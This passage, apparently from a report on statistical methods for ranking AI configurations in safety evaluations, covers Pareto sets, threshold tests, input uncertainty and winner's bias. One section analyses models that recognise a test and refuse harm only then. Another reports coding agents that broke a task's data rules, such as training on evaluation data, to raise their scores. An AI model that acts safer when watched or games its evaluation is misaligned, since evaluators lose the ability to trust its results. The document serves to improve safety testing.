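*SCORE Allocations for Bi-objective Ranking and Selection* (Feldman and Hunter, 2018) derives the allocation that makes the probability of any error fall fastest. Exclusion errors are easy to analyse because they involve one pair of candidates at a time. Inclusion errors are harder to analyse because the dominated candidate has to beat every other candidate on at least one score, and these events depend on one another.

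Feldman and Hunter simplify the problem with "phantom" points, which are the corners between neighbouring members of the Pareto set. The corner between D and B has B's harm and D's usefulness (0.24, 0.50). A candidate that beats this corner on both scores is less harmful than B and more useful than D, so neither dominates it. C is already less harmful than the corner but needs 0.04 more usefulness to reach it. A is already useful enough but needs 0.06 less harm. Two more corners at the ends cover candidates that are less harmful than E or more useful than B.

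Every inclusion error now becomes a comparison between one dominated candidate and one corner. The overall error decay rate is the slowest rate among these comparisons and the comparisons between members. With p members among k candidates, there are p(p − 1) + (k − p)(p + 1) rates, which is 14 in the example but about 21,000 for 1,000 candidates with 20 members. Finding each rate means solving a separate minimisation problem, and the search for the best allocation must solve them all again whenever it changes the shares.

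The SCORE method ("sampling criteria for optimization using rate estimators") avoids most of this work by assuming that dominated candidates greatly outnumber members. Each member then helps to rule out many candidates, so it gets many more runs than any one of them. In the limit, the members are measured so well that their values can be treated as known, and only inclusion errors affect the allocation. A dominated candidate's share is then inversely proportional to its score, which is roughly its squared distance, in standard deviations, from the nearest corner. This is OCBA's σᵢ²/dᵢ² rule with the distance to the frontier in place of the gap to the leader. In the example, C would get about 2.7 times as many runs as A.

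Feldman and Hunter recommend this approximation for 20 to 10,000 candidates, so five are too few. It was fast and accurate in their tests. Applegate, Feldman and colleagues (2020) extended the approach to three or more scores in *Multi-objective ranking and selection*.

SCORE also accounts for correlation between a candidate's two scores, which MOCBA ignores. Suppose a candidate falls short of a corner by a standard deviations on one score and b on the other, and both scores count upwards, so that less harm is a higher score. If ρ is their correlation, its score for that corner is

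(a² − 2ρab + b²) / (2(1 − ρ²))

provided neither shortfall is much smaller than the other. With a and b both at 0.2, the score is 0.040 when ρ is 0, 0.027 when ρ is 0.5 and 0.080 when ρ is −0.5. The candidate therefore needs 50% more runs with the positive correlation and half as many with the negative one. To enter the set wrongly, it has to be lucky on both scores at once, and a positive correlation makes that more likely.

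Negative correlation seems more typical of AI agents. An agent that gives up early completes neither task, so it looks safe and useless in the same run. But correlation hardly matters for A and C, because each beats its nearest corner on one score.

### Finding the set by elimination

The elimination algorithms for a single score also have versions for Pareto sets. *Bandit Pareto Set Identification* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2023) proposed the first ones for a fixed budget, based on Successive Rejects and Sequential Halving. Its method, Empirical Gap Elimination, removes the candidate that is easiest to classify rather than the one with the lowest average. It accepts that candidate if it appears to belong to the Pareto set and rejects it otherwise.

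How easily a candidate can be classified depends on its gap. A dominated candidate's gap is the smallest amount that would bring it into the set if added to both its scores. In the example, C's gap is 0.04 and A's is 0.06. A member's gap measures how close it is to dominating or being dominated by another member, and how close it is to the dominated candidates. The gaps of B, D and E are 0.06, 0.04 and 0.07.

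If the estimates matched these values, the algorithm would accept E first. A and B would then be tied at 0.06. Removing B first would be a mistake, because A would then look like a member. The algorithm therefore breaks ties by removing the candidate that looks dominated. It rejects A, accepts B, rejects C and accepts D.

Kone and colleagues proved error bounds of the same form as those for the single-score algorithms, with H₂ calculated from the new gaps. H₂ is 1,250 in the example, compared with 556 for finding only the riskiest configuration. In their experiments, both versions made far fewer errors than equal allocation, and neither was consistently better.

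*Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits* (Xue, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to runs that differ in cost and tested it on stored results from language models. The test compared 14 configurations (seven models at two temperatures) on accuracy and speed, and repeated the selection 500 times. At the largest budget, the estimated set was wrong 0.4% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 2.6% for equal allocation. On PIQA, which tests physical common sense, the figures were 14.8% and 27.0%. Taking cost into account contributed little, since a version that ignored it had error rates of 0.6% on GSM8K and 16.4% on PIQA.

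The 14 configurations came from full sets of 108 and 132, which contained too many ties and near-ties to identify the correct set exactly. An evaluator with many similar configurations will probably have the same problem and should accept a set that is correct only within a stated tolerance.

These algorithms need to know the budget in advance. *Bayesian Anytime Pareto Set Identification for Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (Saerens, Silue and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that can stop at any time. At each step, it draws a value for every score from the current posterior distribution. Half the time, it runs a random member of the resulting Pareto set. Otherwise, it runs a random member of the Pareto set formed by the other candidates. On eight simulated problems, it did better than the halving version of Empirical Gap Elimination and about as well as the version that removes one candidate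 at a time. It clearly beat both on the problem with 200 candidates.

Saerens and colleagues also measure how much the posterior distributions of these two groups overlap. Less overlap usually meant a more accurate set. On one problem, though, the overlap was small even though a nearly optimal candidate had wrongly entered the set, because the remaining candidates were far behind. The measure is useful for monitoring progress but doesn't give a confidence level.

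### The best candidate within a limit

A developer often needs one configuration rather than a set. If there is an agreed limit on harm, the developer can choose the most useful configuration below it. With a limit of 0.15, only D and E qualify, and D is the more useful of the two. A safety evaluator may instead want the riskiest configuration among those useful enough to deploy. If nobody would deploy a configuration with usefulness below 0.60, the evaluator would select B, because A is riskier but not useful enough.

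The evaluator doesn't have to learn both scores equally well for every candidate. B is more useful than D, so the runs must show that it is too harmful. E is safe, so they must show that it is less useful than D. C is both too harmful and less useful, and it can win only if it wrongly looks better on both counts. If the scores are independent, the probabilities of these two mistakes multiply, so their error decay rates add up. Let cᵢ be the amount by which candidate i exceeds the limit, dᵢ its shortfall in usefulness, γᵢ² and σᵢ² the variances of its harm and usefulness results, and b the best qualifying candidate. The combined rate is then

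αᵢcᵢ²/(2γᵢ²) + dᵢ²/(2(σ_b²/α_b + σᵢ²/αᵢ))

With equal shares, C's first term is almost five times its second, so showing that C is too harmful takes far fewer runs than showing that it is less useful. A good rule of thumb is to rule out each rival in whichever way takes fewer runs.

Making the slowest of these rates as fast as possible gives the following allocation of 1,000 runs:

| Configuration | What the runs must show | Runs |
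|---|---|---|
| A | Harm is above the limit | 41 |
| B | Harm is above the limit | 98 |
| C | Harm is above the limit, or usefulness is below D's | 216 |
| D | Harm is below the limit | 512 |
| E | Usefulness is below D's | 133 |

This lowers the probability of a wrong pick from about 13% under equal allocation to about 7%. More than half the runs go to D, because its harm is only 0.03 below the limit. A, which got the most runs in the search for the riskiest configuration, now gets the fewest. If D were even closer to the limit, nearly the whole budget would go to testing D against it.

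Bian and Tan (2025), in *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget*, proved that no method can achieve a faster rate than the best allocation of this kind, and gave an algorithm that achieves that rate. The algorithm repeatedly draws plausible true values under which its current pick would be wrong, and shifts runs towards the candidates whose results would best rule those values out. It identified the right candidate more reliably than several alternatives in simulations and in a test on film ratings.

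The result concerns the posterior probability of error, so it doesn't conflict with Goldberger's theorem. It assumes normal noise that is independent between the two scores. But it allows each candidate's true values to be weighted sums of known features, so runs of one configuration can provide information about others that share its checkpoint or tools.

Pasupathy, Hunter and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically constrained ranking and selection via SCORE*, give an approximate allocation for when the estimates of harm and usefulness are correlated. An evaluator may also want the whole Pareto set among the candidates that meet the limits. Under fixed confidence, Kone, Kaufmann and Richert (2025), in *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback*, found that identifying the qualifying candidates and their Pareto set together took far fewer runs than finding the qualifying candidates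 first. The two-step method can waste runs on deciding whether a clearly inferior candidate meets the limits.

### Combining the scores into one

The simplest approach is to score each candidate as usefulness minus a weight w times harm, and select the one with the highest score. Every single-score procedure then applies. With w = 1 and 200 runs per configuration, this selects the correct configuration, B, about 94% of the time, whereas the same runs identify the whole Pareto set only 73% of the time.

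However, the best choice depends on the weight, switching from B to E as w rises above about 1.68. Near that value their combined scores are almost equal, so a single-score procedure would treat choosing the wrong one as a trivial mistake, even though B is nearly five times as harmful as E. Lee and colleagues also point out that a choice based on one person's weights may look inferior to someone with different preferences, or to the same person later.

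No weight makes D win. On a graph of usefulness against harm, a weighted sum can select only points that would touch a string stretched over them all from above. At D's level of harm, the line from E to B has a usefulness of about 0.52, which is above D's 0.50, so any weight low enough for D to beat E makes B better still. Yet a developer with a harm limit of 0.15 would want D.

A weighted sum is reasonable when the developer would trade harm for usefulness at a fixed rate. That may be true for minor errors that cost money to correct, but probably not for severe harms, for which a limit is easier to justify. If the people involved can't agree on a weight or a limit, the evaluator can give them the estimated Pareto set with both scores for each member. An evaluator who uses a weight should still store the two scores separately, so that others can apply different weights later. They may then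 need more runs, because an allocation designed for one weight can give too few runs to the candidate that is best under another.

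## When the test distribution is itself uncertain

A configuration's harm score is an average over the tasks in the test, so it depends on which tasks are chosen. If users bring a different mix of tasks, a different configuration may be the riskiest. Simulation researchers call this problem input uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about the distribution of inputs used to compare the candidates. More runs on the same test identify the riskiest configuration on that test more reliably, but they don't show whether it is also the riskiest in use.

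### A ranking that depends on the mix of tasks

Suppose half the items in the running example are browser tasks and half are coding tasks. A does the harmful thing on 50% of browser tasks and 10% of coding tasks, which averages to its true probability of 0.30. B's figures are 20% and 28%, which average to 0.24. C, D and E are each as risky on browser tasks as on coding tasks.

| Share of browser tasks | A | B | C | Riskiest |
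|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (in use) | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 | B |
| 37.5% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | A and B tie |
| 50% (in the test) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.20 | A |
| 75% | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.20 | A |

If only a quarter of the tasks in use involve a browser, B is the riskiest configuration. But increasing the test runs of each configuration from 200 to 800 cuts the chance of picking B from 9% to 0.3%, so the extra runs would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer.

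An evaluator who knows the mix in use can correct for it by weighting the average browser result by 25% and the average coding result by 75%. With 100 runs of each kind, B then ranks above A about 92% of the time.

Usually, though, the evaluator has to estimate the mix from a sample, such as a log of past tasks. Even with unlimited runs, the evaluator will pick A whenever more than 37.5% of the logged tasks are browser tasks. If the true share is 25%, this mistake happens about 10% of the time with 20 logged tasks and about 3% of the time with 50. In *Ranking and Selection under Input Uncertainty*, Wu and Zhou (2019) use the term "perturbation region" for the set of input distributions that put the wrong candidate on top.

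### What happens to the indifference-zone guarantee

In *Input uncertainty and indifference-zone ranking and selection*, Song, Nelson and Hong (2015) studied how input uncertainty affects procedures that guarantee a PCS for gaps of at least δ. According to Song and Nelson's *Input-Output Uncertainty Comparisons for Discrete Optimization via Simulation*, the 2015 paper found that δ has a lower limit, which rises with input uncertainty. If δ is below that limit, the PCS has a maximum below 100% even with infinite runs, so the procedure may be unable to meet its guarantee.

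In the example, each percentage point of error in the browser share shifts the estimated gap between A and B by 0.48 points. With 50 logged tasks, an evaluator therefore can't reach a 95% PCS if the true gap is below about 5 points. With 500 logged tasks, the limit is about 1.7 points. The evaluator couldn't calculate these limits in advance, because they depend on how A and B perform on each kind of task.

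When the test distribution is known, planning for the slippage configuration only wastes runs. Song and Nelson point out that when the distribution is uncertain, it can also lead the evaluator to conclude that no guarantee is possible, even though the real candidates are far enough apart to allow one.

Input uncertainty does more harm when it affects the candidates differently. If a larger share of browser tasks raised every configuration's risk by the same amount, an error in estimating that share would cancel in each comparison, much as item difficulty cancels when candidates share test items. Song and Nelson give the example of a shop choosing whether to restock its shelves to 50, 55, 60 or 65 units. True demand averages 26 units a day, and restocking to 55 is cheapest. It still looks cheapest if the shop estimates demand at 25 or 27, but 50 looks cheapest at an estimate of 24, and 60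 at an estimate of 28. Restocking to 65 isn't cheapest at any of these estimates, so the shop can rule it out without knowing the true demand.

Their procedure uses this idea to produce a shortlist. It calculates a confidence interval for the difference between each candidate and the best of the others, allowing for both kinds of error, and keeps the candidates that it cannot separate from the best. A shortlist can be long because the candidates are nearly equal, which gives narrow intervals, or because the input data are too poor to separate them, which gives wide ones. In the running example, C, D and E are not the riskiest at any mix of the two kinds of task. With enough runs, an evaluator could drop all three and report A and B, along with the browser share at which their order changes.

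### Comparing worst cases

When a single pick is necessary, one option is to list several plausible input distributions and judge each candidate by its worst. Fan, Hong and Zhang (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Selection of the Best*, call this robust selection of the best. Their candidates have costs, so each candidate's worst case is its highest average cost over the list, and the best candidate is the one whose worst case is cheapest. With k candidates and m distributions, their two-stage procedure works as follows:

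1. Run every pair of candidate and distribution n₀ times, and compute the sample variance S² of the difference between each two pairs.
2. Set the same total for every pair, N = h²S²/(δ/2)², using the largest of these variances. Here h is the quantile of Student's t distribution that leaves an error of α/(k + m − 2) in each comparison.
3. Make the remaining runs, find each candidate's highest average cost, and pick the candidate for which it is lowest.

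The procedure halves δ because it can make two kinds of mistake. It may choose the wrong worst case for a candidate, and it may then compare the worst cases wrongly. The error allowance covers only k + m − 2 comparisons, although there are km pairs, because the procedure needs to identify the worst case correctly only for the best candidate.

With five configurations, three task mixes, a δ of 0.06 and the usual variance bound, this takes about 3,200 runs for each pairing of configuration and task mix, or nearly 48,000 in total. Fan and colleagues also offer a sequential version, which drops distributions that are clearly not a candidate's worst, and drops a candidate once its worst case is clearly inferior to another's. In their tests it needed far fewer runs, sometimes by orders of magnitude.

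One test of the approach involved choosing the number of servers for a queue, where costs came from staff, waiting and customers who gave up. The true service times followed a lognormal distribution, but the decision-maker saw only a sample of them. The robust method kept every fitted distribution (lognormal, gamma or Weibull) that a standard test did not reject, while the usual method kept only the one that fitted best. With 50 observations and highly variable service times, the usual method's choices cost 5.3% more than the robust method's on average over 1,000 repetitions. The wrong family fitted best in about 17% of the repetitions, and in those the usual method's choices cost 31% more.

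With 500 observations, or with much less variable service times, the two methods cost almost the same. The robust method's list also included the true family in every repetition, but an evaluator who lists a few task mixes can't be sure that the true mix is among them.

### Reversing the robust criterion

An evaluator looking for the riskiest configuration cannot simply replace "lowest cost" with "highest risk" in this criterion. The evaluator would then find each configuration's lowest risk over the plausible mixes and pick the configuration with the highest such value. With browser shares of 25%, 50% and 75%, the lowest risks are 0.20 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.20 for C, so the evaluator would pick B. This rule favors steady, moderate risk and ignores A's risk of 0.40 at the 75% mix.

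For a safety evaluator, the adverse case is the distribution that maximises a configuration's risk, so the evaluator should look for the highest risk across all configurations and distributions. Here that is 0.40, for configuration A. A developer choosing which configuration to deploy can use the original criterion and pick the one whose highest risk across distributions is lowest.

Taking the maximum twice also simplifies the statistics, because each pair of configuration and mix becomes a candidate in an ordinary selection problem. Any procedure for finding the highest value then applies, without halving δ. Bechhofer's procedure would take roughly 900 runs for each of the 15 pairs. When the mixes contain the same kinds of task in different proportions, the evaluator can save more runs by using one set of runs for each kind of task to calculate the risk for every mix.

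The pick then depends heavily on which mixes the evaluator considers plausible. If 12 of 50 logged tasks involve a browser, a 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 13% to 38%. Within that range, A's risk never exceeds 0.25 and B's reaches 0.27, so the evaluator picks B. If any mix is possible, the evaluator picks A, whose risk is 0.50 when every task involves a browser. Song and Nelson object that a candidate chosen for its worst case will often do poorly under the true distribution. In a safety evaluation, the corresponding mistake is spending effort on a configuration that is dangerous only under a mix that never occurs. But if the concern is someone misusing the model who can choose the tasks, the right measure is the highest risk on any kind of task, regardless of the ordinary mix.

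When the distribution can vary continuously, the plausible cases cannot all be listed. Shi, Hu and Zhong show how to calculate upper and lower bounds on the worst-case average when the family of distributions is known but its parameters are not (*Input Parameter Uncertainty Quantification with Robust Simulation and Ranking and Selection*). For evaluators with a fixed budget, Gao, Xiao and colleagues adapted OCBA to compare worst cases (*Optimal Computing Budget Allocation with Input Uncertainty*, 2016).

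### The candidate most often on top

Worst-case methods give a barely plausible distribution as much influence as a likely one. Kim, Kim and Song (2022), in *Selection of the Most Probable Best*, instead assign each distribution a probability, which may come from updating a prior on input data. They then pick the candidate with the highest total probability of being top:

1. For each distribution, find the candidate that is top under it.
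2. For each candidate, add up the probabilities of the distributions under which it is top.
3. Pick the candidate with the largest sum.

Their main example is a firm choosing which of seven products to launch when it doesn't know how sensitive customers will be to price. The firm considers 20 possible levels of sensitivity. Product 3 has the largest expected market share with probability 0.44, so it is the most probable best. Product 7 has a slightly higher share on average (24.7% against 24.3%) but comes first with probability only 0.23.

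Solving all 20 selection problems equally well would waste runs. Suppose the overall winner's total is 0.20 above a rival's and each distribution has probability 0.05. The rival catches up only if it wrongly comes first under four more distributions, or under two if it takes them from the winner. Individual errors therefore matter less than in an ordinary selection problem, and Kim and colleagues' allocation formula gives less weight to the comparisons involved. Under distributions where the overall winner is not top, its share of the runs shrinks towards zero, because overrating it there can only help the evaluator make the right pick. The formula is approximate, and its error decay rate was on average about 2% below the best possible in one simulated test and about 15% below in an easier one.

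Pooling helped much more. In the product example, an algorithm that used results at one level of price sensitivity to improve its estimates at nearby levels reduced its error probability far faster than the others did.

For risk evaluation, the criterion has the same weakness as PCS: it counts how often a candidate is top but ignores the margin. Suppose the browser share in use is 25% with probability 0.6 and 75% with probability 0.4. B is the most probable best because it is top with probability 0.6. But B leads A by only 6 points in the first case and trails it by 18 in the second, so A has the higher average risk, 0.28 compared with 0.24. An evaluator who cares about the size of the harm should probably compare averages or maxima, and use the probability of being top to decide whether to collect more information about use.

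### Collecting input data while testing

Only more information about use reduces input uncertainty. Wu and Zhou study an evaluator with a single budget for both input data and runs. The variance of an estimated gap is roughly the sum of two parts, one that shrinks with more data and one that shrinks with more runs, so spending the whole budget on either data or runs leaves one part unchanged.

In the running example, suppose only A and B are still in contention, and classifying one logged task costs as much as one run. If the true browser share is 25% and the evaluator tests the two kinds of task in that proportion, the variance of the estimated gap is about

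0.043/m + 0.32/n

where m is the number of logged tasks and n is the number of runs of each configuration. With a total budget of 1,000, the best division is about 206 logged tasks and 397 runs of each. The evaluator then picks the wrong configuration about 3% of the time. With 50 logged tasks and 475 runs of each, the figure is about 6%. In practice, classifying a task is likely to be much cheaper than running an agent on it, which would justify an even larger log.

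*Data-Driven Ranking and Selection Under Input Uncertainty* (Wu, Wang and Zhou, 2022) presents elimination procedures for input data that arrive in batches over time. After each batch, the procedure updates the estimated input distribution and runs each surviving candidate under it. It then averages each candidate's recent results and drops a candidate once the evidence against it is strong enough to allow for both error in the estimated distribution and simulation noise. The average leaves out a set share of the oldest results because they came from a poorer estimate of the input distribution. Leaving out more results reduces bias but increases noise.

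Wu and Zhou show why the stopping rule has to allow for both kinds of error. In a production and inventory problem, they compared two designs whose true difference was about −0.1. Early estimates had the wrong sign, and a rule that ignored input uncertainty would have stopped and picked the wrong design. Their rule used wider limits, which kept the comparison going until the estimate had the correct sign.

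An AI evaluator who labels each test item by kind has less reason to discard old runs, because a new estimate of the mix of kinds changes only the weight given to each kind. The usage log behind that estimate may be the weaker part of the method, since an unreleased model has no record of use and a new capability may attract tasks that no earlier log contains.

### When a model recognises the test

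All these methods assume that a configuration behaves on a test item as it would on the same task in use. A language model may behave differently if it infers from an implausible company name or a conveniently placed password file that the task isn't real. This introduces error into the ranking when some candidates recognise tests more often than others.

Suppose A and B act harmfully in 30% and 24% of runs in real use. A recognises the test in 40% of runs and B in 10%, whatever the task, and each refuses to do anything harmful when it does. Their expected rates in the test are then 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A and 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.216 for B. B ranks first about 82% of the time with 200 runs of each, and about 99.8% of the time with 2,000. A has the higher expected rate in the test only if it mistakes the test for real use more than 80% as often as B does. If both recognised the test in 40% of runs,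 A would still have the higher expected rate, but the gap would shrink from 0.06 to 0.036, and separating them would take nearly twice as many runs as if neither recognised it.

Reweighting the items cannot fix this, because it changes only how much each result counts, and the results themselves differ from what the same tasks would produce in use. Testing every configuration on the same items doesn't help either, because one configuration may recognise an item as a test when another does not.

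Discarding every run in which the model's reasoning mentions a test misses any recognition that the model doesn't put into words, and the remaining runs may be unrepresentative. If A mostly recognises the browser tasks, where it is most dangerous, discarding those runs makes it look safer than it is. Keeping the flagged runs and treating their outcomes as unknown is more cautious. If the flags catch every case, A's rate in use is then between 0.18 and 0.58, and B's is between 0.216 and 0.316. These ranges overlap, so the evaluator can't tell which is riskier. But A could be much worse, which is a good reason to examine it first.

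A better use of the remaining budget is to run both configurations on two versions of each item, one with the suspicious details and one rebuilt from a real task. Suppose A's rate rises from 0.18 to 0.27 in the realistic version, while B's rises only from 0.216 to 0.23, making A the riskier configuration. The evaluator then knows that the original ranking was unreliable and roughly how much the suspicious details changed each rate. If the two versions give the same rates, the models may still be reacting to something that both versions share.

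## From the selected candidate to a risk judgement

Even if A is the riskiest of five configurations both on realistic items and in use, the evaluator may not know how risky it is or whether it is too risky to release. Evaluators often try to identify the riskiest configuration, estimate its risk and decide whether it is too risky to release using one set of runs and one number. Each of these tasks calls for a different division of the runs, and the score of the configuration selected as riskiest tends to overstate its risk.

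### Comparing candidates with a threshold

Suppose a safety policy sets a limit of 0.15 and the evaluator wants to know which configurations are above it. Simulation researchers call this comparison with a standard. The limit, τ, is a known number without noise, so the evaluator can compare each configuration with it separately. For normal outcomes, the chance of putting candidate i on the wrong side decays at a rate of αᵢ(μᵢ − τ)²/(2σᵢ²), where αᵢ is its share of the runs. Making the slowest of these rates as fast as possible gives

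Nᵢ proportional to σᵢ²/(μᵢ − τ)²

This is OCBA's rule for the rivals, with the threshold in place of the leader.

| Goal, with 1,000 runs | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the riskiest (OCBA) | 449 | 395 | 125 | 25 | 6 |
| Compare each with 0.15 | 43 | 103 | 294 | 538 | 22 |

More than half the runs go to D, the candidate closest to the limit, as in the search for the most useful configuration within that limit. With this allocation, the evaluator misclassifies at least one configuration about 8% of the time, compared with about 14% under equal allocation. OCBA's allocation would put D on the wrong side of the limit about a third of the time.

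Machine-learning researchers study the same task as the thresholding bandit problem. In 2016, Andrea Locatelli, Maurilio Gutzeit and Alexandra Carpentier proposed a rule that needs no advance knowledge of the gaps. The next run goes to the candidate with the smallest value of

√Nᵢ × (|X̄ᵢ − τ| + ε)

where ε is a distance from the threshold within which mistakes don't matter. Without ε, a candidate exactly at the threshold could use up nearly the whole budget. With ε at 0.02 and estimates equal to the true values, the rule gives the five configurations about 44, 104, 258, 506 and 88 runs.

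Finding out whether any configuration exceeds the limit can be much easier than classifying all five. If one is far above the limit, the evaluator only has to show that this one exceeds it. About 60 runs of A would be enough to do so 90% of the time, at a 5% false-alarm rate. If none is above the limit, the evaluator has to check every configuration, and the ones just below the limit take most of the runs. The evaluator needs about 820 runs of D to have an 80% chance of showing with 95% confidence that it is below 0.15.

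The evaluator also has to correct for testing several configurations before raising an alarm. If all five configurations were exactly at the limit and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 23%. With 200 runs each, the evaluator can bring this back to 5% by raising an alarm only if the highest score is above about 0.21. Clearing all five needs no such correction, because if one of them is really above the limit, the evaluator can clear the whole set only by wrongly clearing that one, which happens at most 5% of the time.

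### Why the winning score is too high

Suppose ten configurations all have a true rate of 0.20 and each gets 100 runs. The standard error of each score is 0.04. The largest of ten independent normal errors is on average 1.54 standard errors above zero, so the expected top score is

0.20 + 1.54 × 0.04 ≈ 0.26

Selecting any of the ten would be correct, but the top score overstates the selected configuration's risk by about six points. If the policy limit were 0.25, the top score would exceed it about 60% of the time, although no configuration's true rate does. An ordinary 95% confidence interval around the top score would miss the true rate about 22% of the time.

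The bias is much smaller when one candidate is clearly ahead. In the running example, with 200 runs per configuration, the winner's score is less than one point too high on average, because A usually wins even without luck. An evaluator who compares dozens of similar system prompts with a few runs each should expect a much larger bias.

Adaptive sampling adds its own biases. Suppose a rule runs A ten times, drops it if it completes the task fewer than twice, and otherwise runs it 90 more times. A's final score then averages about 0.27, although its true rate is 0.30, because 90 more runs dilute a good start but no more runs follow a bad one. Candidates that a rule drops early therefore usually have scores that are too low.

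Stopping early can exaggerate the winner's lead. Under the pairwise rule for yes-or-no outcomes, the evaluator runs A and B together until one is ten completions ahead. The estimated gap is then ten divided by the number of pairs, negative if B wins. This estimate averages about 9 percentage points, although the true gap is 6, because a lucky streak ends the test early and so produces a large estimate.

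### Saving runs for confirmation

The simplest remedy is to save part of the budget, run only the selected configuration again, and estimate its rate from the new runs alone. Those runs played no part in the selection, so lucky results in the earlier runs can't distort the estimate. The new runs should also use new items, since the configuration may have been selected partly because the first items happened to suit it.

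The table shows three ways to split 1,000 runs between Sequential Halving and confirmation. It assumes that the configurations share items during selection and that their results have a correlation of 0.5.

| Selection runs | Confirmation runs | Chance of a wrong pick | 95% margin of error for A's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 4–5% | ±4.0 points |
| 700 | 300 | about 2% | ±5.2 points |
| 900 | 100 | about 1% | ±9.0 points |

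The middle split seems a reasonable default. Confirmation estimates the selected configuration's rate, which is lower than the riskiest configuration's rate if the wrong configuration was selected.

An evaluator who has already given every configuration 200 runs can instead widen all five intervals enough to cover all the true rates at once with 95% confidence. A's margin is then about ±8.3 points.

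Confirmation runs can still mislead if real use differs from the test. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts late flights. In their main experiment, they ran each of six pairings of an agent and a language model 52 times. They scored each program by AUC, the chance that it rates a late flight as more likely to be late than an on-time one. The starting program scored 0.715.

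The pairings were difficult to rank because the standard deviation between identical runs was typically 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 difference between the best and worst pairings' averages. When two agents using the same model were compared on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28–44% of the time. Reliably detecting the largest difference between agents on one model would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent, depending on the model.

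Choosing a good program was much easier. Keeping the best valid program from three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081. A few attempts may likewise be enough for a red team that wants only one clear example of a failure.

The agents had tuned their programs on flights from 2006, and the main scores came from other 2006 flights. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested the same programs on 2007 flights, the average gain over the starting program fell by about two thirds, from 0.028 to 0.009. The benefit of keeping the best of three attempts fell from 0.0081 to 0.0022. The drop in average gain reflects the change of year rather than winner's bias, because the average includes all the valid programs, not only the best. Fresh runs on 2006 flights would not have revealed this drop.

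Ten of the 312 attempts in the main experiment, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the task's data rules, for example by training on data meant only for evaluation. A risk evaluator should therefore read the highest-scoring runs before ranking the candidates.

### When to keep a shortlist

A single pick is unnecessarily restrictive if the developer can examine several configurations, or if the leaders are nearly tied and would need different fixes. Gupta's subset selection keeps every candidate whose score is within a margin d of the highest:

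d = h√(2σ²/n)

Here n is the number of runs per candidate and h is the constant from Bechhofer's procedure. With 200 runs of each configuration, a variance bound of 0.25 and 95% confidence, d is about 0.108. If the scores matched the true rates, the evaluator would keep A, B and C.

The top candidate drops out only if a rival outscores it by more than d. This is most likely when all the candidates are tied, and h keeps the chance at 5% even then, so the guarantee needs no indifference zone. But the evaluator can't choose the length of the list, and five nearly equal configurations might all stay on it.

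A red team with time to examine exactly two configurations has a different problem, because it must fix the length in advance. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *A Simple and General Approach to top-k Selection*, propose a method for this that works with yes-or-no outcomes and runs in batches. For a list of m candidates, each round has four steps:

1. Use the results so far to update the probability distribution for each candidate's true value.
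2. Set a cutoff such that the expected number of candidates above it is m.
3. For each candidate now on the list, calculate the expected amount by which its true value falls below the cutoff. For each of the others, calculate the expected amount by which it rises above. The sum is an upper bound on the expected opportunity cost of the list.
4. Divide the next batch to reduce this sum as much as possible, using an approximation of what the new results will show.

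Candidates therefore get more runs if they are uncertain and close to the cutoff. For a list of two in the running example, the best cutoff for a large budget is about 0.22, between B and C. Making all five error rates equal would then give B and C about 95% of the runs and A only about 4%, because A almost certainly belongs on the list and the evaluator doesn't need to know whether it ranks first or second.

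Goldberger and Rudi proved that the method's expected opportunity cost, given the data, decays at least half as fast as under the best possible rule. In their simulations with batches, the method did significantly better than existing batch algorithms. A team willing to let the data determine the length of the list may still prefer Gupta's simpler rule.

### What developers report

Published safety reports mostly compare a model with a threshold or with earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that the company used final checkpoints to assess whether the model could speed up AI research, while outside testers received near-final checkpoints. OpenAI tried several prompts and sets of tools where relevant, and described the results as a lower bound on what the model could do.

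OpenAI ran each professional-level hacking challenge 16 times and reported pass@12 "over the best set of rollouts". Pass@12 counts a challenge as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeds. If the quoted phrase means the highest-scoring of several sets, the figure has winner's bias. In a separate test on simulated networks, a model passed a scenario if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.4 Thinking passed 11 of 15 scenarios and an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, passed 12. That difference is weak evidence about which is more capable, because if both models had a 10% chance of success per attempt on some scenario, they would get different results on it about 30% of the time.

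OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports several biology tests run on both the release model and a "helpful-only" version, which is less likely to refuse dangerous requests. On a protein-prediction test, the two scored 0.40 and 0.35. OpenAI put the maximum in its table and compared it with a provisional threshold of 0.60, which it based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts. Reporting the maximum is cautious here because any winner's bias makes the model look more capable. In a comparison between models, reporting the maximum would mislead if one model had more tries than the other. Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 alongside the fully trained model, to see whether either could run an influence campaign.

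No developer appears to have reported using a formal ranking-and-selection procedure to choose which checkpoint or configuration to test. A developer with only a release model and a helpful-only version can test both. A formal procedure would help more with prompts and tools, where a developer may try dozens of combinations and report the best.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It asks developers to state:

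- the exact model version, and how it differs from the released one
- the tools, prompts and sampling methods, such as keeping the best of several answers
- the mean or maximum score, its uncertainty and the number of runs
- the results under other test conditions
- whether the developer set the threshold before running the test

The checklist has no item on how developers chose the configuration whose score they report. Without this, a reader can't tell whether a score of 0.26 comes from the only configuration tested or from the highest-scoring of ten. It would help to add items for the number of configurations tried, the number of runs of each, the selection rule and whether the final score came from fresh runs.

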